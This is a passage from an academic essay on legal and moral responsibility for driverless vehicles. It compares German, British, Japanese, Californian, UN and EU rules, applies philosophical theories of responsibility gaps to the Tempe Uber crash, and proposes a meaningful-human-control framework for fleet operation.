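The notice informs the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit if violations accumulate, whereas an ordinary ticket punishes a driver for one offence. This suits a fleet in which every car runs the same software, because the prospect of losing a permit would matter far more to a large company than a fine for one U-turn. It also depends on the DMV noticing a pattern and acting on it.

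### Duties for manufacturers across borders

German manufacturers and researchers regard the lack of common international rules as the biggest obstacle to selling highly automated cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

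The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. A companion set of rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release and report problems, so their duty continues during operation. These rules set standards for vehicles and their makers, but leave each country to decide who supervises a fleet and who pays for injuries.

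The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if no one proves the manufacturer was negligent. It explicitly counts software as a product, which ends a long dispute. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can ease the injured person's burden of proof. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

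The directive also covers defects that arise during operation. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A carmaker could therefore no longer defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. But the directive applies only to defective products, and a well-designed car can still cause harm if an operating company employs too few assistants or sends the car out in the wrong conditions.

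| Rules | Who holds the duty | What capacity the law requires | When the duty passes | Who pays the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 3 | Driver, even while the system drives | Alert enough to respond to a request | When the system asks or the need is obvious | Keeper's insurer; also the driver, unless they prove they took care |
| Germany, Level 4 | Keeper and technical supervisor | Supervisor: technical qualification, training, licence. Keeper: suitable staff and equipment | To the supervisor when the car needs a decision, though the car must refuse dangerous manoeuvres | Keeper's insurer, regardless of fault |
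| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Self-driving entity, then the user | Entity: competence and sound finances. User: enough time to take over | When the user takes control or the transition period ends | Vehicle's insurer, which can recover the money from whoever is liable |
| Britain, without a user-in-charge | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Competence and sound finances | Never to a passenger | As above |
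| Japan, driverless services | Company with a permit, and its supervisor | Approved plan and trained staff | To the supervisor after a fault, stop or crash | Normally the company or its insurer |
| California, driverless services | Company with a permit | Meeting the permit's conditions | Never to a passenger | Whoever a court finds liable |
| UN rules | Manufacturer | Safety management system and safety case | Continues after release | Not covered |
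| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer | None | Continues while the manufacturer controls the software | Manufacturer of a defective product |

### Duties that people cannot fulfil

These laws support the view that no new theory is needed. Legislators disagreed about whether a driverless car has a driver, and Article 34 bis let them proceed without settling the question. Britain created the user-in-charge and Germany the technical supervisor. Once those laws apply, nobody has to work out from first principles whether such a person has duties. A legislature can close many gaps in active responsibility and liability simply by choosing who will be responsible or liable.

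But a law can be clear about who is responsible and still assign duties that person cannot fulfil. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the German law seems to be written for commercial keepers, and that a private person who wants a driverless car for their own use could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. A family, for example, is unlikely to employ an engineer as a supervisor or inspect the car's sensors every morning.

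A qualified supervisor can also have too many cars to handle. The German ordinance regulates supervisors' education but sets no limit on how many cars each one may oversee. In a power failure like the one in San Francisco, hundreds of cars might stop at dark junctions within minutes. The ordinance would normally require the supervisor to investigate each stop before letting the car continue, and someone would have to move cars that endangered traffic off the road immediately. A supervisor responsible for 40 cars could not do all this in time.

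German law partly allows for this. Supervisors are liable only if they breach their duties through their own fault, so an overwhelmed supervisor may have a good excuse. The keeper must provide suitable equipment and compensate victims in any case. This is fairer than presuming the supervisor is at fault. The law would be better still if it required the authority to check, before approving a service, that its supervisors could cope with many simultaneous stops.

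### Legal liability without blame

The law can also determine who pays or goes to prison without determining who deserves blame. A German keeper pays for an injury even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A British user-in-charge might look up from a book and see the car heading for a child, with plenty of time to brake. If the car has issued no transition demand and the user does nothing, they are protected from prosecution for how the car was driven, though most people would still blame them severely.

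The British rule can be justified despite this case. If users could be prosecuted for what they might have noticed, they would have to keep watching the road, and the car would in practice have only a driver assistance system. Parliament accepted that a few blameworthy people would go unpunished so that many others could safely look away. The rule is technical in form, but it reflects a moral judgement about how much to expect of people. Without such a rule, prosecutors and juries must make that judgement after each crash, as they did in very different ways after the deaths in Tempe and Florida.

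If the crash with the frozen video happened in Germany, the keeper's insurer would pay for the man's broken leg and might recover the money from the developer. The supervisor who approved the manoeuvre would probably not be liable, because nothing in the picture showed that it was out of date. The shift manager, who knew about the freezing video, has no specific role in the German rules. A court might still find the manager negligent under general law, but it would first have to decide what a shift manager should have known and done.

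## Arguments that existing theories of responsibility are enough

If the crash with the frozen video came to court, a judge could decide without a new theory of responsibility what the shift manager should have known. Courts have long made such judgements about factory managers and ships' captains. Several philosophers similarly think that familiar ideas such as negligence, shared risk and supervision already cover automated machines in general, or that any remaining gap does little harm.

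Some of these philosophers write about weapons rather than cars, and most start from blame for harm that has already happened. Running a fleet also depends on the duties people have before any harm occurs. In the Tempe crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted by a phone. The crash is a test of how well the philosophers' arguments cover both blame and these earlier duties. An adequate theory should help determine who was responsible for preventing Herzberg's death, what they needed to be able to do, and when their duty began.

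### Learner drivers and bridges

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for this war crime, because the designers and the commander could not control the weapon's choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who can make enough of their own decisions that others are not responsible for what they do, but not enough to be responsible themselves.

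*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses this comparison to argue against him. A militia leader who arms abducted children is plainly responsible for the people they kill. Similarly, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive alone is negligent. On this view, a machine's partial autonomy doesn't excuse those who deploy it, just as the learner's partial competence doesn't excuse the person who handed over the keys.

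Simpson and Müller accept a narrower gap, which they explain with the example of a bridge. A public authority sets a "tolerance level" for how reliable the bridge must be and under what conditions, for example that it must last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a 7-ton lorry brings it down, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could have done more good elsewhere.

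An automated machine could also kill someone without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller accept this for weapons if the risk to civilians is lower than with an all-human army and as low as technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam that exposes villagers to a new danger, its collapse, but reduces their overall risk of drowning. By the same reasoning, pedestrians who never ride in driverless cars could still benefit from them.

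But a lower average risk isn't enough. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and only 11 die. They object to the second policy because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. By that standard, a good overall safety record would not justify a greater danger to children around school buses.

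This standard is demanding and useful, but it is easier to apply to a bridge than to a fleet of cars, because a bridge stays much the same after its inspection, whereas one software release can change how thousands of cars behave. It may also be hard to learn much from a single crash. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that may acceptably cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate, so somebody has to count the cases. For a fleet, somebody also has to decide whether the cars keep running during the count. Simpson and Müller give public authorities the duty to test and license machines, but do not work out who makes this later decision.

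### Would a gap matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He distinguishes several forms of responsibility, such as having an action reflect on you, having to answer for it, and being held to account. If one form does not fit a case, another may. For example, a programmer who does not deserve blame for a crash may still have to explain the software and correct it.

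Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also doubt that limited knowledge and control make AI a special case. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often understand their own actions poorly and have limited control over them. If we can hold people responsible despite this, Matthias's conditions may be too strict.

Both arguments weaken the claim that traditional responsibility has collapsed, but neither establishes who should do what. Flexible rules for assigning responsibility can also make it easy to blame the nearest human, a problem Elish describes with the concept of the moral crumple zone.

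In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to explain when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. He thinks any gaps that do occur need not worry us much. The challenge is fair for gaps in blame. If an injured man receives full compensation and engineers fix the fault, it is not obvious what he loses when nobody deserves blame. But the challenge has little force against gaps in active responsibility, because people may get hurt if everyone at a taxi company thinks that withdrawing unsafe cars is somebody else's job.

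In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He starts from the idea that some moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. People may pretend that nothing was lost, leave the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

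Danaher's argument for welcoming some responsibility gaps is attractive when a car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two people, since few of us would want a remote assistant to have to choose. But most decisions in running a fleet don't involve such dilemmas, and a company has an interest in presenting its negligence as tragedy. Some Cruise staff, for example, thought the chain of events in San Francisco was too strange for anyone to have foreseen. We can't tell a welcome gap from an excuse until we know whether anyone neglected a duty. Danaher's argument therefore depends on a theory of operational duties and cannot replace one.

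### Sharing the cost among users

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask what responsibility users have if automated cars are safer than the average driver. They worry that making manufacturers liable for every crash would stop them developing cars that save lives. They think manufacturers should still be liable if they knowingly sell dangerous cars, but that much of the remaining responsibility could fall on users.

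One option is to give users a duty to watch the road and intervene, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept for as long as it reduces accidents. For example, if automation prevented 15% of accidents and alert users could reduce deaths by another 15%, users would have good reason to stay alert.

They doubt that people could do this for long. In Germany from 2005 to 2009, cars had an accident causing injury about once every 1.46 million kilometres. The user of a safer automated car might travel 2 million kilometres before needing to intervene, which would take more than 130 years at 15,000 kilometres a year.

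Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that once people typically can't intervene in time, blaming them for failing to do so is a form of defamation. The state would be telling the public that someone's inattention had killed a person, when the accused never had a real chance to prevent the death. This explains what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, in which the accusation is false as well as unfair.

The other option is to hold users financially responsible without requiring them to watch the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject making each user answer for their own car's crashes, because a user whose car hits someone has done nothing different from other users and was only unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that luck can affect blame once a driver has done something wrong, such as driving too fast. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that even careful drivers knowingly impose some risk, so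 there is no sharp line between faultless and guilty drivers. They argue that it would be absurd for luck to make no difference to blame on one side of such a line and an enormous difference on the other.

They conclude that all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance driven. Schwendinger (2024), in *It wasn't me. Responsibility for accidents with autonomous vehicles*, instead suggests dividing responsibility according to who determines the car's speed. The faster someone allows a car to go, the more responsibility they would bear. Unlike a charge per kilometre, this would give whoever sets the speed a reason to lower it.

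A shared fund is a good way to compensate victims, and German law already does something similar through the keeper's insurance. The usual objection is that a fund leaves what Danaher calls a retribution gap, since many people want someone punished. That desire can be dangerous when the only person available to punish is a driver who could not have prevented the crash.

A more serious problem during operation is that paying a premium doesn't prevent a crash. The scheme is meant for cars that are "well-maintained, up to date, non-tampered-with". Waymo's cars were up to date when a new release made them drive past school buses. A common fund doesn't determine who was responsible for finding out whether that release was safe.

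### Supervising a machine that does most of the work

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that philosophers find responsibility gaps because they imagine machines acting alone. An automated car has a limited kind of agency, since it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows rules. But people choose its destination and rules, and can stop it or change its software. Nyholm therefore describes the car as a junior partner in a collaboration that humans lead.

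He compares this to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery and supervises it. Unpredictability does not excuse the person in charge either, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it causes. This is a strong reply to Matthias, because a company that releases cars whose behavior it cannot fully predict has still chosen to take that risk.

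To find the people most responsible for a car's behaviour, Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who supervises and controls it?
- Who can start it, take over or stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least in general terms, how it works?

He adds that responsibility depends on ownership and people's roles. A person in the car who supervises it and would take over when necessary is the main candidate. If the company monitors and updates the car, responsibility shifts towards the company's engineers.

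de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the answers may point to different people. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update it, and a third to observe it. They may also work for separate organisations with different aims. In that case the car takes part in several collaborations at once, and there may be no collaboration among the humans. A list of the people involved then leaves open what each of them is responsible for.

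Nyholm accepts that these cases are difficult and does not try to settle them. His argument also assumes that the supervisor can supervise effectively. Under his questions, even an inattentive driver would count as able to stop the car, unless one also asks how quickly the driver could do so and how many uneventful hours had passed beforehand.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

People sometimes take responsibility for things that were not their fault, as when a head teacher apologises for an accident on a school trip. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens suggest using this practice for military robots. Under their "blank check" arrangement, a person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do.

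In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) examines a more modest version. He assumes that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps and asks whether a person can close one simply by saying the right words, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He argues that someone can make themselves answerable after the harm, and so take on a duty to explain it. He rejects the "blank cheque", under which a commander accepts blame and punishment before anyone knows what will happen.

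The philosopher Trystan Goetze has argued that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for harm caused by the systems they design, even when they are not to blame, because they are so closely connected to those systems.

These proposals suit accountability well. After the Cruise crash, officials needed somebody to come forward and tell them about the dragging. But Kiener's solution depends on a volunteer, and lawyers may advise the people who know most to keep quiet. A company could also put forward a spokesperson who understands little about the software. Goetze's obligation reduces the reliance on volunteers, but it falls on designers and does not obviously extend to a dispatcher or a shift manager. An answer given after a crash also comes too late to protect anyone from that crash, even if it helps prevent the next one.

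### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that philosophers were wrong to see a responsibility gap in harm caused by autonomous machines. In their view, either nobody is at fault for the harm, in which case no blame is missing, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They saw the real danger as a control gap, which exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour is too poor to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level.

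This changes the practical question from who is to blame to how safe the machine must be, which is an improvement because engineers and managers can act on the answer before anyone is hurt. It also fits Veluwenkamp's point, in his earlier paper on reasons, that even if responsibility gaps do not exist, we still need meaningful human control to ensure that the right person has the control that responsibility requires.

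In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, an "epistemic responsibility gap", which is a problem of knowledge, and a "control misalignment", which is a problem of control. The distinction matters in practice because better records might help investigators identify a responsible person but would not enable a remote assistant to brake the vehicle.

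However, someone has to close a control gap. If a fleet becomes too dangerous after an update, someone must have the duty to notice and the authority to withdraw it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account gives a reason to assign that duty but doesn't specify who should hold it during a shift. It also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, as Simpson and Müller's tolerance level does.

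### Joint responsibility in military ethics

Seumas Miller (2025) writes about autonomous weapons, but his account is useful here because it begins with duties rather than blame. Someone who had a duty to prevent something and failed is responsible for that failure. Many of these duties come from institutional roles, such as commander or operator. An organisation can therefore close some responsibility gaps by redesigning its roles to give people new duties.

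Miller also explains how several people can share responsibility. In his example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives an order, and an operator fires. Each acts toward a shared end and relies on the others to do their part. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. Miller thinks organisations may also deserve punishment for such joint failures and that commanders should normally face heavier penalties than their subordinates.

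Miller specifies what a supervisor must be able to do, using the example of weapons that attack automatically unless a human overrides them. In the least troubling version, the weapon waits before it fires, and its supervisors have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgement. In another version, a person is physically able to press the override button but has no time to judge whether to do so. Miller thinks using such a weapon might occasionally be justified in an emergency, but he holds the commanders who chose to deploy it responsible for the outcome.

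The same reasoning would protect a remote assistant who has half a second to answer a request. The managers who decided to rely on such an answer would be responsible for that decision.

Unlike an army, however, a driverless taxi service may have no chain of command, because the developer, the operating company and the contractor that employs the remote assistants can be separate businesses. An engineer and an assistant may not know of each other, so they probably do not act jointly in Miller's sense. The companies could create shared duties by contract, but only if someone first noticed that those duties were missing.

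### Responsibility without constant control

In the crisis response report *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) discusses swarms of drones that help rescuers search disaster areas. He objects that the dominant theories equate responsibility with control, and so assume that a person can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. He considers this unrealistic for someone watching a large swarm through a screen.

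Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie's "traffic-participation view" of moral agency. On this view, people can be responsible without consciously controlling everything they do. They must generally be able to recognise and respond to relevant reasons in their role, and others must be able to hold them answerable through praise, blame and correction over time.

He calls the capacity that operators need "response-ability". To support it, a screen should display conflicting evidence instead of reducing it to one score, and show operators their current role. Records should preserve the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. On East Oltorf Street, such a screen might have shown the assistant the software's estimate of how likely it was that the school bus's signals were on.

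Longo also gives an example in which interface engineers are responsible for communicating uncertainty, operators for interpreting it and intervening, commanders for setting goals and acceptable risks, and managers for training and procedures. When something goes wrong, reviewers should distinguish between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with it.

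Longo's criticism of meaningful human control is partly unfair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly denied that a controller must be close to every action, and Longo later describes such control as a property of the whole system. His more valuable point is that responsibility requires continuing feedback as well as a capable person and a well-designed machine. But he does not say how much competence is enough, and he presents his design recommendations as working hypotheses.

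### The theories applied to Tempe

Most of the theories can identify someone who was responsible for preventing Herzberg's death. Simpson and Müller would look first at Arizona, which should have required a certain level of reliability before allowing the car on its streets. They would then look at the engineers who failed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and at Uber as the user of the car. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would consider much the same parties if the car's risk was unacceptable.

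Applying Nyholm's questions divides the responsibility among Vasquez, the engineers and Uber's managers. Vasquez could stop the car and was best placed to watch the road, while the engineers understood the software and had chosen how the car would brake. Both Vasquez and the managers supervised the test in some sense. De Jong's objection is weaker here than usual because all these people were taking part in one company's test programme, but Nyholm's questions still don't show who was more responsible.

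Danaher's argument does not excuse any of them. Nobody at Uber faced a tragic choice between Herzberg and someone else.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin explain most clearly that a driver can be blamed only if she had a real chance to foresee the danger and prevent the crash. By the NTSB's account, Vasquez probably had that chance, so blaming her for looking away was not defamation. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also ask whether people can stay attentive enough for long periods, and Uber had left Vasquez to do so alone.

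The design has another fault under Miller's conditions. His automatic weapon waits so that a human can step in, whereas Uber's software sounded the alarm only after its delay, too late for any driver to act on it.

The theories differ most over when the duty began.

| Position | Who was responsible | What they had to be able to do | When the duty began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Müller | Arizona, the engineers and Uber | Set, meet and respect a required level of reliability | Before release; for Uber, also during use |
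| Tigard; Königs | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Danaher | No answer, as the choice was not tragic | No answer | No answer |
| Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin | Vasquez, if she had a real chance; users share the cost | Foresee the danger and react in time | No precise answer |
| Nyholm | Vasquez and Uber, unranked | Supervise, stop or update the car | While they supervised it |
| Kiener | Whoever came forward | Explain what happened | After the crash |
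| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | The designers, Uber and the regulator, if the risk was too high | Keep the risk acceptable | Before release |
| Miller | Vasquez, the managers and the engineers, jointly | Judge and override in time; design workable roles | When each took up their role |
| Longo | Everyone with a role, each for their own part | Recognise and respond to relevant reasons | No precise answer; the duty is continuous |

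Miller comes closest to answering all three questions. On his account, an important moment came months before the crash, when Uber removed the second crew member. One person now had to stay alert without a colleague, and the managers who created this new role had a duty to check that people could perform it. Longo's account adds a duty to keep checking. Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings of their drivers, so they missed chances to correct those who looked away.

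Neither account specifies how long one person can reasonably watch alone or how often a manager should review the recordings. They also don't specify what evidence should have led Uber to put a second person back in the car, such as whether video of one driver looking at a phone would have been enough or whether it would have taken video of ten drivers.

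## Building a framework for operation from meaningful human control

Before its test programme began, Uber could have decided how many recordings of distracted drivers it would take for the company to put a second person back in the cars. Someone would have had to choose the number, watch the recordings, and have the power to act on them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn meaningful human control (MHC) into practical instructions like these. They have made good progress on who can influence an automated vehicle and how, but much less on who must act and by when.

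### Adding the vehicle and the road

The proximity scale runs from society's distant values to a driver's near intentions. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert and colleagues extend it to vehicles and infrastructure, because people build their reasons into both. In a vehicle, distant reasons are reflected in its operational design domain (ODD) and the laws it has to meet, and nearer ones in the goals and limits of its control software. In infrastructure, the scale runs from the design of a road to its traffic lights and lane markings.

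*Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language version of the same work by Calvert, Johnsen and George, describes a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles. To get past, it would have to cross a solid line, which its software forbids. A traffic management centre can permit it to cross in that one place. The employee who gives permission is effectively a remote assistant, even if they work for a public road authority and have never met anyone from the car's operating company. The extended scale helps identify people like this, who would not be on the company's own staff list.

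### From a problem on the road to a change in the car

The scale shows who can influence a car at one moment. Calvert and colleagues drew a second diagram, which they call an operational process design, to show changes over time. It places a car at the centre with two possible controllers, the automated driving system (ADS) and a human driver. The vehicle's designers, government and regulators, society, and the traffic and roads the car encounters surround it.

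Control can improve in two ways. In "implicit proximal updating", a driver or self-learning software gets better through experience. For example, a driver who almost hits the car in front may keep a longer distance next time. In "explicit distal updating", someone outside the car decides to change the car, usually by sending new software. Driver training also counts as distal updating because it updates the human controller.

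Calvert and colleagues also want designers to leave a margin for error, which they write as:

Reasons of the ADS → human reasons + b

The ADS should follow human reasons as closely as possible, with a buffer, b, in case it gets them slightly wrong. The buffer could be extra time for a handover or a request for confirmation before a manoeuvre. Nobody can calculate b from this formula, but it is a useful reminder to make the ADS more cautious than its designers think necessary.

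One of their cases concerns entertainment on the car's central screen. At the end of 2020, Tesla began to allow video games while the car was moving. It said the games were only for passengers, but drivers could also play them when they were supposed to be supervising the automation. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could accidentally show television and internet programmes during a drive.

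The two problems reached the engineers by different routes:

| Step | Mercedes-Benz | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on the road | Drivers can watch programmes | Drivers can play games, and some do |
| Who notices | The company | The media and the public |
| Who applies pressure | Nobody outside the company | NHTSA, which investigates more than half a million cars |
| Distant update | The company reports itself, recalls the cars and changes the software | The company locks the games while the car is moving |

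Both companies removed a distraction, but not the boredom that makes drivers welcome one. Calvert and colleagues suggest further updates, such as better warning systems in the car and training that prepares drivers for inattention. They add that a driver who nearly crashed while playing may have learned from it. This would be near updating, but it would also be a dangerous way to learn.

The case shows why a company should look for problems itself. Tesla's games were available to drivers for about a year, but Tesla locked them about a week after the investigation began. The diagram has arrows for both routes but includes no deadlines or duty to pass information along.

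Near updating also works less well for remote staff. A driver who misjudges a gap sees the result immediately, but a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer may move on to the next car and never find out. An operating company therefore has to give remote staff the feedback that a driver gets by being in the car.

### Nine principles and a general framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, widened the approach to autonomous systems of every kind. After reviewing work on weapons, driving and health care, he proposed nine principles:

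- Distinguish near control, such as steering, from distant control, such as regulation.
- Meet the tracing condition, so that capable people understand the system and their responsibility for it.
- Meet the tracking condition, and let people challenge the system's performance.
- Consider the whole system and how its parts affect each other.
- Use MHC to evaluate systems in service as well as to design them.
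- Provide for both near and distant updating.
- Involve a broad range of affected people and organisations in design and evaluation.
- Make clear what the human and the machine each do when they share control or take turns.
- Build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not lead to disaster.

Calvert acknowledges that redundancy "does not currently exist in MHC theory". This is a serious omission for operation. Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, so a company could meet this requirement with a single well-trained remote assistant and no backup for that assistant's mistakes.

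His general framework arranges the parties in three layers. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, trainers and the surroundings come next, and government, regulators and society are in the outer layer. An organisation first identifies which of these exist in its case. It then asks who can exert control, whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so, and what backup there is if they fail. To adapt the framework to a field, the organisation defines the points at which a human should intervene, adds procedures for escalating critical decisions, and tests the arrangement with the people concerned.

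In Calvert's example of a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, the rules must state whether physicians, the hospital or the system's provider has ultimate responsibility, but the hospital still has to choose among them. Similarly, a taxi company that used the framework would have to write down who can take its cars off the road, but would get little help in deciding who that should be. Calvert accepts this limit, since he presents the framework as guidance that needs more detail in each field.

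### Tests that keep up with the software

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts warned that nominal liability differs from real responsibility. If a regulation names a driver who cannot do the job, the underlying problem may persist because everyone thinks the regulation has dealt with it.

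They propose replacing the single driving test with continuous assessment. Drivers of automated cars might have regular checks that are revised when the software changes, take short courses as some professionals do, or practise emergencies in a simulator. The vehicles would also need continuous assessment, with a safety certificate that covers each software update as well as the hardware. Calvert and Zgonnikov conclude that authorities can no longer test drivers and vehicles separately, because safety depends on how they work together.

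The workshop is evidence of what some well-informed people consider urgent, but it did not test whether the measures work. The organisers opened it with a talk on MHC, which probably influenced the discussion. Better training does have some experimental support. In a 2020 study that Calvert and colleagues describe, drivers who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long as specially trained drivers to give driving their full attention.

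Waymo's school bus recall shows why a certificate should be tied to a specific software version. According to Waymo, its cars began driving past stopped school buses only after the August 2025 software release. A certificate issued in July would have covered software without this fault and would not have been evidence that the next version was safe.

But certification can also delay repairs. Waymo began to install its correction on 5 November. If a regulator had needed another month to approve it, Waymo would have had to keep the faulty version on the road or stop the whole fleet. Regulators could let companies restrict their service immediately, for instance by avoiding certain streets, and require approval only before they lift the restriction. They could also issue quick provisional certificates for urgent corrections while the cars avoid the situations that caused the problem.

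### What a framework for operation would contain

The framework below combines MHC with ideas from law, human factors and other theories of responsibility. None of the authors discussed so far has proposed it as a whole.

The framework begins with a list of roles and four conditions for each. A company would have to show that it meets the conditions before putting a vehicle into service.

| Role | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Ability |
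|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, standby user or safety driver | What the system cannot do, and who is driving now | Take the wheel | Enough for a slow but competent person | Respond well after a long, uneventful trip |
| Remote assistant | How old the picture is, and what the car will do with the answer | Decline to answer, or keep the car stopped | Enough to look properly | Judge local traffic from a screen |
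| Remote driver | The delay, and what the cameras miss | Stop the car | A delay short enough for safe steering | Drive by video |
| Shift manager | Current faults, violations and waiting requests | Take cars off the road | Minutes, without waiting for a committee | Recognise a pattern and resist pressure to ignore it |
| Senior managers of the operating company | How the current software performs on their roads | Restrict or suspend the service | Hours or days | Weigh safety evidence against business interests |
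| Developer | How each release changes the car's behaviour | Correct or withdraw a release | Enough to test before release | Test the software together with the people who will assist it |
| Regulator | Violations and near misses, including unpublished ones | Limit the service | Soon enough to prevent repetition | Check the company's evidence independently |

Meaningful human control (MHC) supplies much of this table. Tracing covers knowledge, later versions of the theory add ability, and the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include authority. Calvert's framework has most of the roles but no shift manager. The table needs two further premises. The first is that everyone with a duty must meet the conditions, whereas tracing requires only one suitable person. The second is that time needs its own column, because an assistant who is competent with ten seconds to look may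 be useless with only one second.

The next part is a rule for handovers, under which responsibility for a task passes when the receiver meets the four conditions and has accepted the task. A warning sound alone does not transfer responsibility. Until the handover is complete, whoever has the task keeps it and must be able to continue or stop safely. If the receiver never becomes ready, the car does whatever is safest in that place, and the company must explain why it relied on someone who was not ready. A receiver who could easily have been ready but chose to ignore the request is also at fault.

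MHC does not define the moment of transfer, although Calvert's principle of clear roles implies that someone should. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has a similar rule, but a user's legal protection under the Act can run out before the user has regained control. A stricter rule that kept the protection in place until then would be fairer to slow users, but it would lead to more disputes about whether a user was ready. Under the stricter rule, a remote assistant who answers a question becomes responsible for the answer but does not take over the driving, and the developer remains responsible for what the software does with the answer.

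The operating company also has ongoing duties to check each release on its own roads, employ enough staff for bad evenings as well as average ones, and decide in advance how many violations or waiting requests will lead to a restriction. MHC supports these duties when combined with Miller's idea that whoever creates a role must make it possible to perform, but it does not specify the numbers. Engineers can estimate the risk of waiting for a fifth violation, but a public authority should have a say in whether that risk is acceptable, because the people exposed to it never agreed to the company's policy.

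MHC supplies the framework's requirements for records more fully than its other parts, since an investigator has to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. For each request to a remote assistant, the company should keep the software version, the images as the assistant saw them, the wording of the question, the possible answers, and the time taken. It should also record who approved the software release and on what evidence. In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert and colleagues suggest that companies and authorities work through what-if scenarios together and write action plans, which investigators could consult after an incident. MHC does not settle who may see these records, but an accused driver or assistant needs access to them, even if they embarrass the company.

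The last part is a duty to revise the design after an incident. Distant updating describes how a revision reaches the car, but the duty must be added as a premise, along with a deadline and a restriction on the service while engineers work on the correction. The company should then count incidents after the correction and let an outsider check the count.

### Applying the framework on East Oltorf Street

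In the Austin incident, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from a stopped car about a school bus's signals. The NTSB had published only preliminary information and was still determining the probable cause, although the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) suggests a simple explanation.

Under the framework, the remote assistant had a duty to look carefully and to decline to answer if the picture was unclear. If the flashing lights were plainly visible and there was enough time, the assistant was careless and deserves some of the blame. If the picture was out of date or the screen offered only "Yes" and "No", the assistant deserves much less blame, perhaps none. In either case the assistant owes investigators an account of what was on the screen, and good records would let them check it.

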